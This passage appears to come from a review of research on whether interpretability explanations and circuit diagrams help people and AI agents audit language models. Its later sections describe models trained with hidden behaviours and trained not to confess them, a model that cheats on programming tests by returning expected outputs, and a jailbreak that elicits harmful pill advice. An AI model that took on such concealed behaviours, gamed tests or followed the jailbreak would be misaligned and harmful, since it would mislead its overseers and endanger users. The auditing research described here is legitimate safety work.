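The explanations in these experiments could be incomplete or misleading. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a complete and accurate view of the model gives better results, in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that multiplied each detail of an apartment by a fixed number and added up the results. Some saw all these numbers, and others saw only the model's prediction. The model used either eight details or just two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area.

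Every group saw the same apartments and the same predictions, except for one unusual apartment on which the two models disagreed. Any difference between people who saw the numbers and those who did not must therefore have come from how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the two-detail model with its numbers were the best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-detail model without its numbers.

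One invented apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was much too high. In the first experiment, people who could see the $350,000 figure corrected the price less than people who could not. The second experiment, which used lower prices typical of the whole United States, gave the same result.

The third experiment removed this disadvantage. Participants estimated the price of every apartment before learning that there was a model, and they saw their own estimate again when they made their final decision. Those who saw the model's numbers then corrected its mistakes about as well as those who did not.

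The researchers thought of two possible reasons. Participants in the first two experiments might have been too absorbed by the numbers to notice the strange combination of rooms. Participants had also guessed the model's prediction before giving their own price, and those who understood the model guessed higher, which might have raised their own prices.

In the fourth experiment, the researchers therefore stopped asking people to guess the prediction. Seeing the numbers still made people worse at correcting the unusual prices, so guessing could not fully explain the effect. But when a message in red pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, this disadvantage essentially disappeared.

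This supports the idea that people overlooked the oddity because they had too much information. It is not proof, because the message told them what to look at, which would also help people who were inattentive for other reasons. Whatever the reason, a complete and faithful explanation made people worse at noticing a serious error until someone drew their attention to it.

The researchers themselves used the same numbers to find the model's weakness. They saw that it gave too much weight to bathrooms, so they designed apartments that would expose the problem. Seeing inside a model may therefore help people predict where it will fail, even though it doesn't help them judge one output after another. Circuit diagrams may also be better suited to predicting failures.

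### Overtrust among data scientists

Technical training does not prevent these problems. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists census data, a model that predicted income and a tool for explaining the model. Some used SHAP, and the others used a generalised additive model, which can show the effect of each feature on its own chart. The researchers had prepared six problems that data scientists often meet at work.

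| Problem | Found by |
|---|---|
| The data were from 1994 and might not suit current use | 10 of 11 |
| A few errors were not enough to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| Some missing ages had been replaced by the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| The same information appeared under two names | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours had been divided into arbitrary groups | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |

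Participants found an average of 2.5 problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as finding one. They still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

The replaced ages created a spike in predicted income at exactly 38, which was plainly visible on the charts. One participant noticed it and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The chart showed the fault, but the participant took it as evidence that the pattern was real. An auditor could make the same mistake with an odd path in an attribution graph.

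The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no less willing to deploy it. Few people in any group mentioned suspicions about the model, the data or the tool. About two thirds of all respondents rated the model favourably for deployment.

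Everyone in both parts of the study had an explanation tool, so the study cannot show that the tools increased trust. It does show that people who work with models can have evidence of a fault in front of them, feel that they understand it, and still approve the model.

### Why people accept a faulty explanation

People can usually tell at once whether an explanation sounds sensible, but finding out whether it is true takes more work. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well Theta justified its answers. Explanations of right answers averaged 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers 5.51, so the explanations gave participants no reason to be more careful with the wrong answers.

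Three of the 12 explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that Brazil had more than two thirds of South America's population, followed by figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which make the share roughly half. People evidently noticed some of the contradictions, but they still accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it did not.

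A circuit diagram may offer even fewer clues that it is wrong than a written explanation does. Readers can see when two sentences contradict each other, but a diagram with a wrong label can look consistent. Readers find a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" convincing because they already know the geography, and they would find it just as convincing if the model had not used that path.

People may also take technical detail as a sign of competence. Several participants in Kaur and colleagues' study trusted the tools partly because the tools were popular and publicly available, or because they produced unfamiliar kinds of chart. Kim and colleagues interviewed 16 people before their main experiment, and nine regarded ChatGPT's explanations as at least partly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. A model's stated reasoning need not match its computation. A circuit diagram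 could correct this mistake, but readers could as easily assume that the diagram is more faithful than it is.

It would be wrong to assume that a circuit diagram persuades people merely by looking scientific. In 2008, David McCabe and Alan Castel reported that people rated the reasoning in articles about brain research more highly when a brain image accompanied the text, but later attempts to repeat the finding mostly failed. In 2013, Robert Michael and colleagues combined ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people and found that a brain image had little or no influence on whether readers agreed with an article.

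Better evidence supports the idea that empty or irrelevant explanations can persuade people. Kim and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people found explanations compelling even when they had little content, or content that experts considered irrelevant. But more persuasive language does not always increase trust. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, people followed the AI most often after neutral explanations. Extremely persuasive explanations had no significant effect on reliance, perhaps because their exaggerated and manipulative language put readers off.

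In the survey with rearranged charts, people's confidence in the model depended on what the charts contained, which is further evidence that not just any picture raises trust. The placebo-controlled experiment with apartment listings found that some genuine charts helped and others did harm.

### The cost of checking

Even a reader who suspects that an explanation is wrong may not think it worth checking. If false alarms cost nothing, a check is worthwhile when

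p × c × L > k

where p is the probability that the output is faulty, c is the probability that the check reveals the fault, L is the cost of missing it and k is the cost of the check. If 2% of outputs are faulty and a check reveals half of the faults, then p × c is 0.01, and the check is worthwhile only if missing a fault costs more than 100 times as much as the check. A reviewer who skips most checks under these conditions may be making a reasonable choice.

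Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people roughly weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task without it. In some, for example, people judged the nutritional content of a meal from a photograph, and the AI explained its answer by listing the ingredients. To check the explanation, a participant had to estimate each ingredient's contribution, which was no easier than estimating the total.

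In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI in harder mazes but not in easy ones, where the result matched earlier research. Checking a proposed route is much easier than finding one, so a good explanation saves more effort in a harder maze.

In further studies, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanations were easier to understand and when they could earn more money for being right. In the last study, they put a higher financial value on explanations that were easier to use or that were for harder mazes. These results are good evidence against the view that explanations inevitably cause over-reliance. But a maze is an unusually favourable case, because anyone who follows the route can see whether it reaches the exit.

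Fok and Weld (2023) make the same point more generally in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation helps someone taking advice from an AI only if it lets them verify the answer, and that a description of the AI's reasoning often does not. They also think that for most tasks, no kind of explanation makes verification easy. The difference between sources and explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment supports their argument, because the sources offered independent evidence. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source.

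The effort needed for checking also helps explain why more detail can be harmful. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out what simple models would predict, and how the prediction would change if the input changed. Accuracy fell as the number of calculations rose. A diagram that adds every relevant step may be more faithful but also harder to check, which gives readers more reason to accept it without checking.

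### Making people think before they see the answer

A designer can also try to keep people from accepting an answer too quickly. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing functions", such as asking people to commit to an answer first or making them wait for the AI's explanation. People accepted fewer wrong answers as a result.

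They also accepted fewer right ones, so some of the improvement came from a general increase in suspicion. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, a conflict similar to the one in the argument-map experiment.

The apartment experiments indirectly support asking people to commit to an answer first. In one of them, people estimated every price in advance, and they did no worse when they saw the model's numbers. But that experiment also differed from the earlier two in other ways, including a shorter training phase, so the early estimates may not have been the only reason.

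An auditor could take the same precaution with an attribution graph by writing down, before opening it, which features and paths a sound model should have and which would suggest misbehaviour. It would then be harder to explain away a path that didn't fit, as the data scientist explained away the spike at age 38. The auditor might also raise more false alarms, especially when a graph differs from expectations for harmless reasons, such as pruning.

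### Does a circuit diagram make checking cheaper?

If the auditor only wants to know whether an answer is right, a circuit diagram usually makes checking slower. Looking up the capital of Texas takes a few seconds, while experts have needed hours to understand a single attribution graph.

Circuit diagrams are meant to show whether the model reached its answer for an acceptable reason. They should therefore be compared with other ways of checking this, such as changing the suggested answer in the cosine example, which takes about a minute. Suppose an auditor has three hours and can either read one graph or try 100 changes to the prompt. The graph is the better choice only if it is more likely to reveal the fault than all 100 changes together.

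A diagram can still save effort if it helps the reader choose which test to run, as the bracket circuit did with long lists and the jailbreak graph did with punctuation. The reader does not have to trust the diagram, because the test gives the same result whether or not the diagram is right. This is the closest circuit diagrams have come to the proposed route through a maze.

A diagram saves the most work when it applies to many outputs. An auditor who studies the bracket circuit for a day learns something that applies to every list the model processes. An attribution graph covers a single prompt, so the auditor may have to repeat most of the work for the next one.

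Other conclusions from a diagram are much harder to check. The hardest is that the diagram contains nothing suspicious, because this gives the auditor no prediction to test. It is also the easiest conclusion to reach, so it is where a circuit diagram is most likely to produce unjustified trust.

Trusting a circuit diagram too much can also lead auditors to make false accusations. In most of the experiments on explanations, the explanation supported the AI's answer, so people who trusted it accepted more answers. A circuit diagram can also give auditors a reason to reject an output. Auditors who trust its labels will reject a sound output if part of the circuit is wrongly labelled "deception", and will accept a faulty one if a wrong label makes it look harmless.

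## AI agents as readers of a model's internals

Experts need hours to understand a single attribution graph, so they can examine only a tiny share of what a model does. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) cites an estimate of one to two hours to annotate one fully. At that rate, annotating 1,000 graphs by hand would take a researcher between six months and a year of full-time work. The paper's automated method costs about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one of about 585.

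Some of the new systems only group and label the graph's nodes for a person to read. Others are AI agents that examine the model's internals and report a conclusion, so the person reads the report instead of the graph.

### Machine-written labels

ADAG, which Arora and colleagues released in April 2026, automates everything from tracing the circuit to labelling the boxes. In their experiments, the nodes were neurons instead of transcoder features. For each neuron, ADAG calculates how much of its activity comes from each word of the prompt, and how strongly it pushes the model towards or away from each likely next word.

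ADAG groups neurons whose lists are similar. If a is the similarity of two neurons' input lists and c is the similarity of their output lists, with negative values set to zero, their overall similarity is

s = 2ac / (a + c)

Two neurons that respond to the same words (a = 0.9) but affect the answer differently (c = 0.1) get a similarity of 0.18, whereas a simple average would give 0.5. The low score keeps them in separate boxes. A box that mixed neurons supporting an answer with neurons suppressing it would mislead the reader. In a test with 16 groups, 0.1% of the pairs within a group had opposite effects on the answer, compared with 14% to 20% for three standard methods. The researchers still choose the number of groups by hand.

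One language model then proposes descriptions of each group, and another tries to predict the group's numbers from a description alone. A description scores higher when these predictions correlate better with the real numbers. Arora and colleagues compared ADAG's descriptions with an expert's on eight groups that people had picked out of a Dallas circuit. ADAG's descriptions of the groups' inputs scored about the same as the expert's (an average of 0.774 against 0.779), and its descriptions of their outputs scored higher (0.812 against 0.648). The comparison favours ADAG because it wrote 20 candidates for each description and kept the one that scored best on this same test.

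Patel and colleagues (August 2026) use a simpler method. GPT-5 mini describes each feature from five passages that activate it and a list of the words it promotes or suppresses, then sorts the descriptions into named groups. They compared these groups with the ones people had made in 15 graphs of Gemma-2-2B. In one test, a language model read a group's description and had to pick which of ten features belonged to the group. In the other, it had to pick which five of ten passages activate features in the group.

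| Who made the groups | Right feature picked | Right passages picked |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Machine, using the 50 strongest features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Machine, using all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Nobody (random groups) | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Chance | 10% | 50% |

The machine's groups probably scored higher on picking features partly because the test uses the same written descriptions that the machine sorted. The test also drew its wrong options from ungrouped features, so a method that grouped nearly every relevant feature left only wrong options that were easy to reject. On the passages, the human and machine groups scored about the same.

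A language model wrote a new description for every group, including those made by people, so these tests did not use the labels people had written. No person took either test. The results show that the machine's groups are at least as coherent to a language model as people's groups are, but they do not show that an auditor would understand the machine's groups better.

For 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one, the method found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas. It did worse on arithmetic, where the labels were too coarse to capture how the model calculates. It also labels each box without using the links between features that the arrows show.

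Automatic labelling makes it practical to search many graphs for surprises. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia passages and had another model, GPT-5.4, rate how interesting each was. They read the top ten and found two worth reporting. In one, Gemma completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and the graph contained groups for rivers, though the passage did not mention water. When the researchers let Gemma continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning ahead. Nobody knows how many interesting graphs were missed, and rating graphs for interest might not identify misbehaviour.

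In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) present software that measures each feature's activity on a few related prompts, then names and groups the features by fixed rules. To test the groups, they suppressed those for one state, strengthened those for Texas, and checked whether the model would answer "Austin" instead of the other state's capital. It did so for 40 of 49 states with the software's Texas groups, 38 with groups made by people, and none with random features.

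The method did less well on some other subjects. It redirected the answer 72.8% of the time across all pairs of US states, but only 18.9% of the time for painters' first names. It appeals to auditors mainly because every decision to put a feature in a box follows a written rule, so a person can look up the reason and correct it.

### What the reader of a summary cannot check

To label a group of neurons, ADAG uses one language model to describe what activates the group, a second to describe the group's effect on the answer, and a third to condense the two descriptions. Someone who reads only the label can't tell which neurons are in the group, which passages don't fit the description, or what the software left out of the graph.

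Arora and colleagues, for example, studied a jailbreak in which a hurried user writes that they have five pills left over from breakfast and that the model's earlier advice was "ridiculous". Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, gave harmful advice, such as taking all five pills at once, in 28% of its responses. ADAG divided the circuit into 20 groups. Switching off the group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the rate of harmful advice to 88%, and doubling the activity of a group that responds to the word "ridiculous" raised it to 90%. The labels helped explain why the jailbreak works.

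Switching off a third group, labelled "urgent medication reminders", eliminated the harmful advice. The researchers could see where in the prompt the group acted, and they think that in this case it helps the model follow instructions of any kind, although the label suggests that it deals with medicines. Elsewhere in the paper they call the same group "medical pronouns".

The reader of a summary also can't see how an agent reached its conclusion. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave agents 84 small circuits with known answers, taken from models built to carry out short programs, and asked them to work out what each component did and what the whole circuit was for. Of the four language models they tried, the best at sorting components into five categories got 79% right, compared with 44% for always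 choosing the most common category. The best at identifying the circuit's purpose got 83%. The models did less well at describing components in writing, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1.

These agents had to follow a fixed routine of observing a component, proposing an explanation and testing it by intervention. The researchers also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, without the routine. It identified the circuits' purposes about 77% of the time, as often as an agent that used the same model with the routine. But it ran an intervention in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it guessed from the examples without loading the model under study. Someone who read only the final explanations had no reason to trust one more than another.

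Performance on small circuits was also a poor guide to performance on an ordinary model. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the best explanations of the small circuits, but it correctly described only 1 of 10 components in an arithmetic circuit from Llama-3-8B, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly described 8. Gemini often mistook signals that merely accompany the answer for causes of it.

Comparing an agent's labels with published human ones is an unreliable way to evaluate the agent. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent that seemed competitive with experts on six circuits from earlier research. They found that the language model behind it, Claude Opus 4.1, could recite at least one of the circuits from memory, including the position and function of each attention head. The model did not mention this while analysing the circuit. The human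 labels also had faults. Researchers had described one head as attending to the previous token, but in a wider test that token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that disagreed with the label would have lost marks for a reasonable answer.

### Agents that follow the links

Tan, Kabir and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Oracle*, let agents use an attribution graph to answer a plain-language question, such as whether spurious features drive a prediction. The agents follow the graph's links from node to node over several steps. This work comes closer to an audit with a circuit diagram than the other experiments with agents do. It appeared at two workshops of ICML, a machine learning conference.

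The researchers tested the system on three tasks: detecting spurious features in the circuits of probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity), discovering what models had learned to keep secret, and finding interventions that would jailbreak a model. On each task, it matched or beat methods that were designed for that task and did not use the graph.

This result is encouraging because one general system matched several specialised ones without any extra training. It is weaker evidence that the graph itself helps, because the system differed from the comparison methods in other ways. For example, its agents could strengthen or weaken features to see what happened. An agent might also have found the answer by reading labels one at a time, without using the links.

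This test used "Taboo" models, which have learned to keep a word secret, and such secrets may be especially easy to find without links. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple strategy that works on these models, which is to flag any concept that is active just as the model starts its reply but appears nowhere in the conversation. The agents also knew what kind of thing they were looking for, as the judges did when SHIFT removed a gender bias.

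### Informative tools and failed audits

AuditBench tests whether an agent can find a behaviour it hasn't been told about. Sheshadri and colleagues trained its 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. They taught the behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, audited every model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 audits per tool.

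Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box tools also use its internal activity. The table shows how often the agent succeeded when given one tool in addition to chatting with the model, which it could always do.

| Tool added to chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with many prompts written by a second model | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with many such prompts | 53.2% |
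| Choosing the start of the model's reply, with many such prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of test conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering a user, which can reveal information it has learned to leave out of its answers. All the tools in the table except the last are black-box. Sparse autoencoders, the white-box tool closest to an attribution graph, added little for any type of model. This tool listed the strongest features while the model responded to 50 general questions, so it could easily have missed a behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances.

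One exception involved scepticism about regulating AI, which appeared only when the user discussed particular laws. The agent audited a model that had learned this behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It found the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits by chatting and in 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders showed features for AI governance and for criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. Two of the black-box tools still did better, with 15 successes each.

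The internals did not help the agent audit a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. When the agent made the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This suggested what to test, and the agent then succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, depending on how the model had learned the behaviour. An ordinary prompt might not have revealed that trigger.

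Some tools gave accurate clues in separate tests but did not improve the audits. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three reasons for it.

Agents often failed to use a good tool, or used it badly. When they had text completion but had to write the prompts themselves, they did not try it in two thirds of the audits, and their overall success rate was no higher than with chat alone. When they could choose the start of the model's reply, they often chose words the model would probably have used anyway. The large gains came when a second model supplied varied prompts.

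Tools also distracted agents from better lines of inquiry. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering often made models falsely confess to misbehaviour, and agents then followed these false leads. On the easiest group of models to audit, Petri's summaries lowered the success rate by 5 percentage points and honesty steering lowered it by 11.

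Finally, agents could have the right evidence but fail to interpret it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong hint about where to look. The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating.

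The results also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by about 4 points, whether the models had learned from documents or conversations. An interpretability tool that works well on one set of planted faults may therefore fail on another.

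### Predicting what would change the answer

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training can leave unusual traces inside a model. Karvonen and colleagues therefore studied natural behaviours, using a system called CHIVE that looks for unexpected responses and then edits the prompt to find their causes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses it gave the wrong range for the function's results, apparently because it relied on the names "max" and "min". When the investigating agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

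The researchers turned thousands of such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often the model behaved in a certain way. Half of the claims in the test were true. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than the auditor in AuditBench, read the conversation and the proposed edit and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It did this with no other information and then with one of three tools that read the model's internal activity:

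- an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes the activity in sentences
- a sparse autoencoder, which lists active features with their labels

The measure of success was AUROC, the chance that a random true claim gets a higher probability than a random false one. Like d′, it measures discrimination.

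None of the tools helped. Across all the settings the researchers tried on 1,294 claims about Gemma, the change in AUROC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and none of the changes was statistically significant. They got the same result with a second target model, and with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro making the predictions. They also had Claude Fable 5 work overnight to improve the instructions and settings for each tool, but the tools still didn't help.

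The agent took the tools' output into account, which sometimes corrected its prediction and sometimes misled it. The output nearly always mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour. But the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims. The agent had to infer the cause from two concepts being active near each other.

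The links in an attribution graph are meant to supply this missing information. Neither AuditBench nor CHIVE tested attribution graphs, so their results are not evidence that the graphs fail. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that finding causes may require access to a model's circuits or weights. They also consider it possible that the activity contains the information but current tools don't extract it.

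The predictions would not be easy even with a graph. A graph of the randomNum response might contain a path from "max" to the wrong range, but it could miss the cause if the names mainly changed where the model attended. The graph also describes only the original prompt, so the reader would still have to judge what the model would do with the new names.

Karvonen and colleagues also question how often interpretability tools are needed to suggest an explanation. They took four published cases in which researchers had used natural-language autoencoders to explain odd behaviour, and asked Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 to guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. In the case that closely resembles the misreported tool result in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, both models' first guess was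 right in all ten attempts.

This is compatible with AuditBench, where agents struggled to form the right hypothesis, because those agents had to discover the odd behaviour themselves. In these four cases, somebody had already noticed and described it. Once an auditor has a specific response to explain, possible causes are easy to list, and a circuit diagram would be most useful for deciding between them.

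### From agents to people

Unlike people, agents receive a graph's nodes and links as text, so crossing lines don't confuse them, and they can work through hundreds of labels without getting tired. Their results are therefore not evidence of whether a drawing helps human auditors, and a graph too dense for a person might suit an agent well.

Some of the agents' failures also seem unlikely in a trained person. For example, the agents left a tool unused in two thirds of cases, which an expert who had chosen it for an audit would hardly do. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve, though CHIVE shows that a stronger agent does not necessarily benefit more from a tool.

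Other failures resemble mistakes that people have made. Agents that stopped questioning the model after reading Petri's summaries were like the participants who studied heat maps one at a time and missed a simple pattern in the classifiers' answers. Agents that saw features for programming problems but did not suspect cheating were like the data scientist who saw the spike at age 38 and decided it made sense. These similarities make it plausible that people would also struggle to turn a circuit diagram into a successful audit, but they don't show how often.

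Positive results with AI agents should be treated with more caution than negative ones. In Hong and Roth's experiment, the same explanations seemed to help language models far more than people, so if Circuit Oracle's agents benefit from attribution graphs, people may benefit much less. A failure to help agents wouldn't rule out a benefit to people either, because Claude Opus 4.8 may already get most of the useful information from a conversation, and someone who reads it less well would have more to gain from a tool.

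There is some direct evidence that people can find hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game in which three of four teams detected a model's hidden goal of exploiting the system that scored it. The teams had a range of tools, so their success doesn't show what a circuit diagram would add. Such games are hard to repeat because people who have learned the answer can't play again, which is a large part of the case for using AI agents.

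People may increasingly review an agent's report on a circuit instead of the circuit itself, and they could accept a wrong report for the same reasons they accept other persuasive explanations. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible to human reviewers, and accepting only explanations that have passed an intervention test. A reviewer could then repeat a test without understanding the whole graph. None of these studies measured whether reviewers would repeat the tests, or whether they would catch the agent's mistakes if they did.
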